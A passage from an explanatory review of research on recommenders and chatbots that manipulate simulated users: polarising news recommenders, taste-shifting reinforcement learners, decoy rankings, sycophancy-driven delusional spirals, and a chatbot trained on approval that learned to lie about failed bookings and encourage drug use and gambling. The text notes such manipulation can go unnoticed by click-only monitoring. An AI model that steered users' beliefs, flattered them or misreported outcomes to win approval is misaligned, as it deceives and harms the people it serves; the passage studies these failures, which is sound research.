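*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), a study of business strategy, supports the last row. It models an app whose users return more often as their satisfaction builds up. When the chance of returning jumps at certain levels of satisfaction, and content that pleases users more earns proportionally less, the most profitable policy is either to move satisfaction to one of those levels and keep it there, or to show the most lucrative content forever and let satisfaction collapse. If the chosen level is above the user's starting point, the app gives up revenue at first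 to earn more later.

Early investment becomes a problem when people don't foresee what it will do to them. It isn't harmful in itself, since Calvano and colleagues' users enjoy it, and kale was an investment too. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, shows that a monopolist selling to people who are even slightly naive about their own addiction does best by charging less than cost for small amounts and more than cost for large ones. If customers predict their consumption correctly, it sells every unit at cost and profits from a fixed fee. According to *Addictive Platforms*, more competition doesn't necessarily help, and can make services more addictive and lower in quality when attention is scarce.

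## What have recommenders learned to do to simulated users?

Between 2020 and 2022, five studies trained recommenders on simulated users they could influence, then examined the resulting policies. Some recommenders changed their users without planning ahead, others learned strategies with several stages, and one left its users' beliefs mostly unchanged.

### Changing the audience

A learning system's output can change the data it receives later. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender can cause it by changing who uses the service, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what its users like. The shift can also be good. A system that predicts collisions and warns drivers should make collisions rarer, even though this makes its predictions wrong.

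To study the problem, they simulated a news platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Two things then change:

- **Loyalty:** the loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
- **Interests:** that type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales its interests so that their squares add up to 1.

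The chance that the next visitor belongs to a given type is proportional to e^(that type's loyalty). If a type keeps an interest of 0.8 in what it sees, 100 visits raise its loyalty by 2.4. This makes its visits 11 times as frequent relative to those of a type whose loyalty hasn't changed, and the extra visits raise its loyalty further. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up the whole audience.

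The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the user's next click. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which adds an outer layer that copies successful learners. They used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the platform. Every ten steps, the least accurate fifth became copies of the most accurate fifth.

Both methods changed the users, as the two rules guarantee. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might change its users more as a side effect, so the researchers compared learners with the same accuracy to check whether they were exploiting their influence. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less change below it. The researchers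 concluded that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive.

A learner whose past recommendations have made its audience more predictable scores better at the next comparison, and its copies spread. The small test game mentioned earlier isolates this effect. At each step, a player cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a full point at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. With large populations and frequent copying, many learned to cooperate. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any copying, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

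Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This "context swapping" greatly reduced cooperation in the game but failed on the news platform. They suggest it doesn't suit the platform because the copies develop different audiences, which need different recommendations. Their platform results held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. They describe the platform as an extremely crude picture of reality.

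### Probing, polarising and satisfying

Kasirzadeh and Evans, in work first posted in 2021 and published in 2023, tested a recommender that plans ahead, unlike the learners on that platform. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It gets 1 point per click, and the discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as early ones. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked.

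The training population has five users, with these initial click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is above 1 on average. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The researchers capped every click probability at 0.75 to stop users from clicking on everything.

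Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the strong left user sees only left-wing articles, she clicks on 12 of the 30 on average. If she first sees seven right-wing articles, she clicks on only 0.7 of those on average, but her probability of clicking left-wing articles rises to 0.75. She then clicks on about 17 of the 23 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of about 18.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each state. With enough training, this method provably approaches the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, might have settled on a harmless policy even when a harmful one would have earned more reward.

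The policy the recommender learned for left-wing users has three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly shows left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's clicks reveal her leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing articles, even though she rarely clicks on them. In the second half, it returns to left-wing articles, which she now clicks more often. The policy for right-wing users follows the same pattern with left and right swapped.

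The recommender mostly shows the centrist user centrist articles throughout. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists, so the recommender can't gain anything by showing them articles they dislike. This makes the centrist a partial control, since a recommender that was only exploring would probably have shown every user articles they disliked. The three phases also appeared with four users outside the training population, including one who had a 0.5 probability of clicking left-wing articles and a 0.05 probability of clicking other articles.

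The researchers compared this policy with a much simpler one, which picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. The simpler policy earned a similar reward without a strategy of polarising users, so a company might lose little by choosing a safer policy. But Q-learning arrived at the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it, because it maximises clicks and polarising users earned slightly more of them.

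The simple policy is an imperfect comparison, though. A left-wing user sees about three right-wing articles during the policy's random phase, so some of the policy's later clicks also come from polarisation. A better test would be the comparison described earlier, with the same Q-learner trained on users who don't polarise.

They say their model of polarisation is greatly simplified. They recommend further tests with more sources, longer sessions and users whose tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. They also recommend replicating the work with deep Q-learning, which is closer to what large recommenders use.

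### Steering users on purpose

A master's thesis inspired by their work provides a partial deep-learning version. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gives each user a single political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Articles fall into seven categories, from far left to far right. After each recommendation, the user's belief moves by an amount proportional to

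d(1 − d²),

where d is the article's position minus the user's belief. If the gap between them is less than 1, the article attracts the user, and if it is larger, the article repels her. The effect grows as the user clicks more, on the assumption that people trust a platform more as they use it. Users who click too rarely may leave.

Sparr first trained a deep Q-learner that earned 1 point for a click on any article and lost 1 if the user left. On average, it changed users' beliefs only slightly. It gathered left-wing users around −0.5 and right-wing users around 0.25, close to where the two groups were already concentrated, and fewer users ended up with extreme views. Sparr notes that this might still count as polarisation, because the average distance between users' beliefs grew.

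The click rule probably explains why this learner didn't push people to the extremes. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on how close the article is to the user's belief, so a moderate user who sees moderate articles clicks about as often as an extreme user who sees extreme ones. The recommender therefore gains little by changing anyone's beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans' users, by contrast, click more often once they are polarised. Sparr's result therefore doesn't show whether a deep learner would find a polarising strategy that increased clicks. Two of the 2026 simulations described earlier, RecLoop and Livella and colleagues' study of habits, don't show this either, because their recommenders don't plan ahead.

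Sparr mainly wanted to know what would happen if a designer set out to change people's beliefs. Two more deep Q-learners earned points only for certain clicks. One was rewarded for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, the other for clicks on centrist, lean-left and lean-right ones. Each recommender then served the same 1,000 test users for up to 500 recommendations:

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
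|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule (explore, then show the favourite category) | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The polarising recommender moved most users to about −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed lean-left and lean-right users articles that matched their views, then switched to more extreme ones once the users were engaged. It also showed lean-right users some far-left articles. Sparr describes this as a nudge to the left, but when the gap between user and article is larger than 1, the equation moves the user to the right. Centrists were the hardest to move, and nearly half of them quit.

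The depolarising recommender also worked gradually. It showed far-right users right-wing articles until they were likely enough to click on lean-right ones. Most users ended up near −0.25 or 0.25, with a smaller group at 0. The recommender had no incentive to bring them closer together, because clicks on lean-left and centrist articles earned the same reward.

The polarising recommender's click rate was only one percentage point lower than that of the recommender rewarded for any click. Someone monitoring only clicks and departures would barely notice the difference, even as users moved to the extremes. Sparr doesn't claim that any company was polarising users this way, or even that the recommenders of the time could do it to real people.

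### Moving tastes to where choices are predictable

In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, a recommender can earn more engagement by moving users to tastes that make their choices more consistent. The simulation represents tastes and items as directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's tastes, so it is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

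Users start with tastes around 130 degrees. The consistency of their choices, set by β in the choice model, peaks at 80 degrees, where β is 1, and again at 270 degrees, where β is 4. If a feed contains every kind of item equally often, average engagement per choice is 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees. When users revise their tastes, they give their current tastes 90% of the weight.

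A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.99 moved users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in the more predictable of two regions. A myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

#### The natural-shift baseline

Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender as a baseline and call the changes in taste under it natural preference shifts. Ideally, the baseline would be how each user's tastes would change if they could see and process all the available content, with no feed choosing for them, but nobody can collect such data. The random recommender shows each kind of item in proportion to its share of all the content. In the simulation, most users' tastes drifted towards 80 degrees under it, away from the region favoured by the other two recommenders.

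The researchers then scored each item a user chose against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had by then under the random recommender. The table gives the average total for each policy. The penalised versions, explained below, were also trained to do well on the second and third scores.

| Scored by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
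|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning earned 31% more engagement than the myopic policy. But the items users chose matched their initial tastes about as poorly as items at right angles to those tastes would. The chosen items matched users' natural-shift tastes even less.

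#### How the penalty works

For each of the two reference tastes, the penalty is based on the gap between the user's actual engagement and the engagement those tastes would have given. If r is the actual engagement, r₀ the score by initial tastes and rₙ the score by natural-shift tastes, subtracting a third of each gap gives

r − (r − r₀)/3 − (r − rₙ)/3 = (r + r₀ + rₙ)/3.

The penalised recommender therefore maximises the average of the three scores. Suppose a user's tastes have moved from 130 degrees to 270 degrees. An item at 270 degrees scores 1 by her current tastes, −0.77 by her initial tastes and −0.98 by natural-shift tastes at 80 degrees, for an average of −0.25. If her tastes had stayed at 130 degrees, an item there would have averaged 0.88.

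With this penalty, the reinforcement-learning recommender kept users' tastes closer to both reference paths. Its score, judged by users' initial tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The sum is higher partly because the recommender was trained to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues also found that the penalised recommender beat the unpenalised one when both were trained on a user model learned from past choices.

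The long-horizon recommender had a lower sum than the myopic one when the objective was engagement alone, but a higher sum when the objective included the penalty. So making a recommender myopic limits the harm from a bad objective but can also prevent it from doing well on a better one.

The penalty still depends on the choice of reference tastes. In this simulation, the natural path leads towards the lower of the two peaks in consistency, and nothing shows that users are better off there than at the higher one.

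### Gaining clicks by steering choices

A recommender can also change what people choose without changing what they like. To detect this in *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) show each simulated user every item on its own before the recommender starts. The items a user is most likely to click count as that user's favourites. The researchers call it manipulation if the recommender then gets more clicks but a smaller share of them goes to favourites.

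Their first simulation uses the decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes a similar one look better. A traveller chooses between a fast, expensive trip, which is her favourite, and a slow, cheap one. The decoy is a third trip, slower and more expensive than the cheap one. The traveller is more likely to look at options near the top of the list. Putting the cheap trip and the decoy first raises the average click rate per option only from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the favourite's share of the clicks falls from 50% to 24%.

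Zhu and colleagues then trained two ranking models on different mixtures of neutral lists and lists that exploited the decoy. One model scored each item separately, while the other considered the whole list. The more decoy lists the data contained, the more both models steered users away from their favourites. When the data contained only decoy lists, the model that considered the whole list steered users away more strongly. Neither model planned ahead, so a company could reproduce an old system's manipulation just by training a new system on the old one's records.

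The researchers also tested three other settings. The table compares a policy that follows users' initial preferences with one that seeks the most clicks and has direct access to the simulated users or to facts about the items:

| Setting | Policy | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Initial preferences | 19.6% | 84% |
| Search results | Most clicks | 23.2% | 55% |
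| Topics of varying quality | Initial preferences | 36.3% | 67% |
| Topics of varying quality | Most clicks, planning ahead | 38.6% | 28% |
| Items in NetEase games | Initial preferences | 43.8% | 100% |
| Items in NetEase games | Most clicks, reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 57% |

In the games setting, some of the extra clicks replaced clicks on favourites. For every 100 items shown, users clicked on roughly 31 favourites under the reinforcement learning policy, compared with 44 under the policy that followed their initial preferences.

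The models trained on recorded data generally fell between the two policies. In the topics setting, a model that ignored users' recent clicks got a click rate of 37.3%, with 53% of clicks going to favourites. A model that used them got a click rate of 38.3%, with 32% of clicks going to favourites, and changed users' preferences about twice as much.

The topics setting is the RecSim environment in which good content uses less of a user's time budget. Ie and colleagues treated moving people towards better topics there as a benefit, while Zhu and colleagues count the same behaviour as manipulation because it moves people away from their initial favourites. The planning policy got fewer clicks than the other policy for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards.

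They also measure how much each user's ranked list of favourites changes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In the games setting, the reinforcement learning policy scored 0.77 and the policy that followed initial preferences scored 0.65, so most of the change happened even with a recommender that wasn't designed to steer users.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the search and games experiments that recommenders can manipulate real users. But the users in both were models fitted to records of people's behaviour. The reinforcement learning policy trained directly against one of these models, so some of its extra clicks may come from the model's errors.

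## Can a perfectly rational simulated user be manipulated?

Most of the simulated users described so far have a built-in weakness, such as a pull towards the familiar or an impulsive side that keeps scrolling. Several researchers have tested whether a system can manipulate a user without such weaknesses by simulating one who reasons perfectly. Unlike Bernheim and colleagues' users, who choose their tastes, she only wants to know whether something is true, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

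### What Bayes' rule allows

The rule is simplest with odds. A belief of 60% means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. When evidence arrives, the user multiplies her odds by

(probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose each day's headline either supports or opposes a claim. It supports the claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A supporting headline multiplies the user's odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and an opposing one divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 60%, she moves to 69.2% after a supporting headline and 50% after an opposing one. She expects a supporting headline with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Her expected belief after reading the day's headline is therefore 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as before she read it.

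The same holds for anyone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. So nobody can move her belief in a chosen direction on average, as long as she is right about how likely each piece of evidence is.

### Persuading a judge who knows the strategy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that a rational person can still be influenced a lot even when their average belief is fixed. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates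 nothing, and convicts 30% of defendants if his investigation reveals everything.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant therefore has an even chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

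The prosecutor's investigation doesn't change the judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty, since 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at 0% still average 30%. It also doesn't change how many mistakes she makes. With the investigation, she wrongly convicts 30 innocent people instead of wrongly acquitting 30 guilty ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any spread of beliefs in a rational receiver that averages to the receiver's starting belief. How much the sender gains depends on how certain the receiver must be before acting. In their example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. If the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 30.3% of cases, hardly more than the 30% from revealing everything.

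### A chatbot that agrees with its user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to people who become convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. The paper cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 such cases. The suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes.

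Their simulated user wants to know one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two data points, such as news items. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5. If vaccines were in fact dangerous, that probability would be 2/5.
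3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π, it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

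They compared two kinds of user. The naive user believes that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth. The informed user knows about both strategies but not how often the bot uses each. She starts by considering every value of π equally likely and learns about π and the vaccines together. They also compared a bot that could invent data with one limited to the two true data points.

| | Bot can invent data | Bot limited to true data |
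|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but above the honest-bot baseline even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Far fewer, above baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Fewer than for naive users, above baseline from π = 0.2 |

#### Why the naive user spirals

Each report shifts the naive user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. With an honest bot, about 0.8% of users would eventually reach that confidence by chance alone.

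A fully sycophantic bot that can invent data echoes her. If she leans 60% towards one side, she hears a report for that side 60% of the time, not the 52% she expects, and her belief after the next round averages 61.5%. This breaks the rule that her expected belief should stay the same, because she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. The small shift repeats every round until she is nearly certain of one side or the other. The facts about vaccines don't affect this process, so half of these users end up certain of the falsehood.

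Inventing data causes some of the harm even without sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that makes up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. By the same calculation, a bot that always did this would mislead about 23% of naive users within 100 rounds. The sycophantic bot caused significantly more spirals than the random one at every π above 0.

Limiting the bot to true data helps because it can only choose what to report when the two data points disagree, which happens in 48% of rounds. But once a naive user's belief in the truth falls below about 29%, most of a fully sycophantic bot's reports support the falsehood. When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, 64% of the reports she hears support it, even though 60% of the underlying facts support the truth. With these numbers, about 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood without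 hearing a false report.

Chandra and colleagues found that a bot limited to true data misled informed users more effectively than one that could invent data. They suggest that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention. Informed users got better at spotting a sycophantic bot that invented data as π rose, because its replies then closely tracked the users' own statements.

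### How far can a correct model of the bot protect her?

The title's "ideal Bayesians" covers two different kinds of user. The naive user calculates perfectly but has a false model of the bot, and the 50% figure applies to her. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal users as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but the naive user isn't such a limit, because someone who ignored chatbots would stay at 50% and never spiral.

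The informed user is a much better candidate for such a limit, and there is a ceiling on how often she can be misled. Imagine 20,000 conversations. Vaccines are dangerous in half of them and safe in the other half, matching her even starting odds, and each bot's π is drawn from the range she considers possible. At most, she becomes 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous in all 10,000 conversations where they are. Since her model is correct, she must be right at least 99% of the time when she first reaches that confidence. So for every 99 conversations where she reaches it correctly, there can be at most one where she reaches it wrongly. She can therefore be misled in at most 10,000/99, or about 101, of the 10,000 conversations where vaccines are safe.

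Her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is therefore at most 1/99, or 1.01%, averaged over her prior on π. This holds for conversations of any length. It also holds however skilled the bot is at manipulation, even if it invents data, as long as she has the right list of strategies and the right probability for each.

Because the bound is an average over π, the rate at one value of π can be higher if it is lower at others. The published figures fit this. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the vertical scale in Chandra and colleagues' charts stops at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users. In a replication, Konigsberg's *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026) found rates of 44.5% for naive users at π = 0.8 and less than 0.2% for informed users at every π tested. However, its conversations lasted only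 50 rounds, and it ran at most 1,500 of them for each informed-user setting, so 0.2% would be three users or fewer.

Chandra and colleagues anticipate the objection that small rates don't matter, noting that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is true, but an honest source of noisy evidence would also mislead about 0.8% of the people who listened to it for long enough. The effect of a bot's sycophancy is the increase over that baseline, which is a fraction of a percentage point or so for an informed user but can be almost 50 points for a naive user.

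The bound loosens quickly under other assumptions. In general, it equals the user's starting odds on the falsehood divided by the odds at which she acts. A user who starts at 50% and cancels her vaccination at 75% confidence could be misled up to a third of the time. One who already gives the falsehood a 90% chance could reach 99% up to 9% of the time. People who already lean toward a strange belief when they come to a chatbot are probably most at risk, but the simulations leave them out because they start every user at 50%.

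#### Which user do real people resemble?

Some people seem to fall between the two. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two well-known cases, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. The model does not include the second reaction, because its users care only about the truth.

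*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) supports the idea of a feedback loop. It analyses real chat logs in which 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the person. The logs came from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, so they can't show how often such loops start. The better fit also doesn't show whether these people were reasoning correctly from a wrong model or reasoning badly.

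The value of π is uncertain as well. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on tests of frontier models in 2025. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes those tests as using medical and mathematical questions, with models changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed in 14.7% of cases. A chatbot that gives in under pressure doesn't necessarily pick the most flattering evidence in every reply.

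### Other rational users who get stuck

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a milder kind of sycophancy. Their user tells the chatbot her current hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples drawn as if that hypothesis were true. She treats these examples as independent evidence from the real world.

The average belief across many such users doesn't change. The chatbot picks examples according to the users' own hypotheses, so they see examples exactly as often as they expect. But each user becomes increasingly certain. If a false hypothesis starts with a 30% probability, about 30% of users end up convinced of it, however long they talk. With honest examples, they would have converged on the truth. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that a population of users is safe.

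They tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. GPT-5.1 supplied further examples in one of five ways:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
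| Told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| Chosen to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no instructions left people about as overconfident as one told to confirm their guesses. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant, and people dropped out of the random condition most often, which may have made its result look better than it was. The puzzle also took about five minutes, and nobody had feelings about its subject. Still, the experiment shows real people making the naive user's mistake, at least on a small scale.

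#### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people who estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. A language model learns from their stated beliefs and, without flattering anyone, broadcasts a combined estimate, which they treat as independent evidence. Because the estimate already includes their own views, each person counts their own view again.

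Let N be the number of agents, including the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Evidence that makes a round trip through the AI and back to all N − 1 people returns multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Below 1, the echoes die away and everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements permanently dominate. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. In simulations, the group's estimates converged on the truth at 0.9, but at 1.1 the group became confident in a wrong value in all 15 runs.

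"Wrong" here means not exactly right. If the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out, the group could be locked into an estimate close to the truth. The unwarranted confidence is more worrying, because it would stop the group from correcting a large error. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people probably give each voice less weight in a larger group, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.

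In another test of the idea, 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano debated topics from r/ChangeMyView while consulting an "authority" that secretly only summarised their own views. The agents' opinions converged. In real ChatGPT logs, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after some new model releases, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose in other cases.

#### Passing it on

Konigsberg's replication adds a listener who talks to the user for ten rounds, after the user's 50 rounds with the bot, and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. If the user is naive and the bot is fully sycophantic, the listener's belief in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower than if the bot had been honest. At π = 0.8, the difference is 9.8 points with a naive user and 9.4 with an informed one. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but not the people they talk to, because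 their errors sound moderate and don't raise suspicion.

The simulation doesn't support that explanation, because the listener never becomes suspicious of anyone, so sounding moderate can't make a difference. The comparison is also with a user who has learned the truth from an honest bot. An informed user who decides that her bot is worthless stays near 50% and has little information to pass on. Her listener then scores as "contaminated" for missing good evidence, even if nobody has pushed the listener towards the falsehood. The listener does lose something, but a warning about sycophancy couldn't be expected to supply evidence that the bot never gave.

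Other follow-ups drop the assumption that the user is rational. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models belief as a landscape with two stable points, one of them delusional. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, add a social network to this model and show that a few well-connected people who learn the truth can pull the rest out of the delusion. These "teachers" ignore everyone else and move towards the truth at a preset speed, so the model assumes the hardest step, which is getting the first few people to believe the truth.

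### What "manipulable" means for a rational user

If manipulation means making a user's beliefs wrong on average, a system can manipulate the naive user but not a user with a correct model, because no strategy can shift the informed user's expected belief, as she calculates it. The system can still control how her beliefs spread out around that average, which is enough if its only goal is to influence what she does. In the prosecutor example, the judge ends up assigning a probability of either 0% or 50% to guilt, and the prosecutor chose those numbers because the judge convicts at 50%.

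Whether the judge has grounds for complaint depends on the baseline, as it did with recommenders. She does no worse than with no investigation, so she has no reason to refuse the prosecutor's evidence. But an honest investigation would have let her avoid all 30 wrongful convictions.

Unlike the prosecutor, Chandra and colleagues' bot has no goal. It follows a fixed rule of agreeing with each statement, and is as likely to push a user who starts at 50% towards the truth as towards the falsehood. The simulations therefore show that a user can be vulnerable, but not that a system would learn to exploit her. A model by Paul Gallacher, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, partly addresses this gap by letting the bot's sycophancy rise or fall with the user's satisfaction. Sycophancy can then emerge without anyone building it in.

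To check whether a rational simulated user has a correct model of the system, a designer can draw the truth and the bot's strategy at random from the user's starting beliefs. Chandra and colleagues instead fixed the truth in advance, so their users could only be misled in one direction. With random draws, a user with a correct model will be right about 70% of the time when she is 70% sure, and 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. If she is wrong more often than her confidence implies, her model is false, and the test is measuring how the system can exploit that mistake.

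## What do chatbots learn when trained on simulated users' approval?

The sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations follows a rule that its designers wrote. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, tests whether a chatbot would learn similar behaviour without such a rule if it were trained to win users' approval. The experiments start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds of training on simulated users' approval, it was encouraging drug use and lying about flight bookings.

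Companies have good reasons to train on approval. Users' ratings cost nothing to collect, unlike those of paid annotators, and satisfied users come back.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a new batch of simulated users, 160 per environment.
2. A second language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the model's own probabilities, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 give 7.2.
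3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest play no part in training.
4. The chatbot trains on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely.

KTO needs only a label for each reply, which is all that a thumbs-up button provides. Many other methods need two answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better. Williams and colleagues converted ratings into thumbs up or down because language models were very bad at following instructions to give that feedback only occasionally.

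Since the labels depend on rank, a reply can get a thumbs up without pleasing the user much. If every reply in the first round is cautious, the least cautious ones may still rank highest, and the next round then starts from a slightly more indulgent chatbot.

### Four settings

The researchers built 28 scenarios, which they call sub-environments, in four settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 conversation openings for each scenario and a second set for each therapy scenario, 128,000 in all.

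| Setting | Scenarios | Turns | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 1 | Approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | 4 | 2 | A booking, which always fails with an error the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 8 | 2 | Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
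| Political questions | 4 | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except that GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in action advice, where Llama wasn't realistic enough.

The instructions to these models largely determine which replies score well. In the overspending scenario, the rating model is told that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In booking help, it is told that the user doesn't like errors, and the chatbot is told that the user won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. High ratings for harmful replies are therefore expected, and the finding is that a safety-trained model discovered these replies through random sampling and adopted them, as did Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

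### Singling out the gameable users

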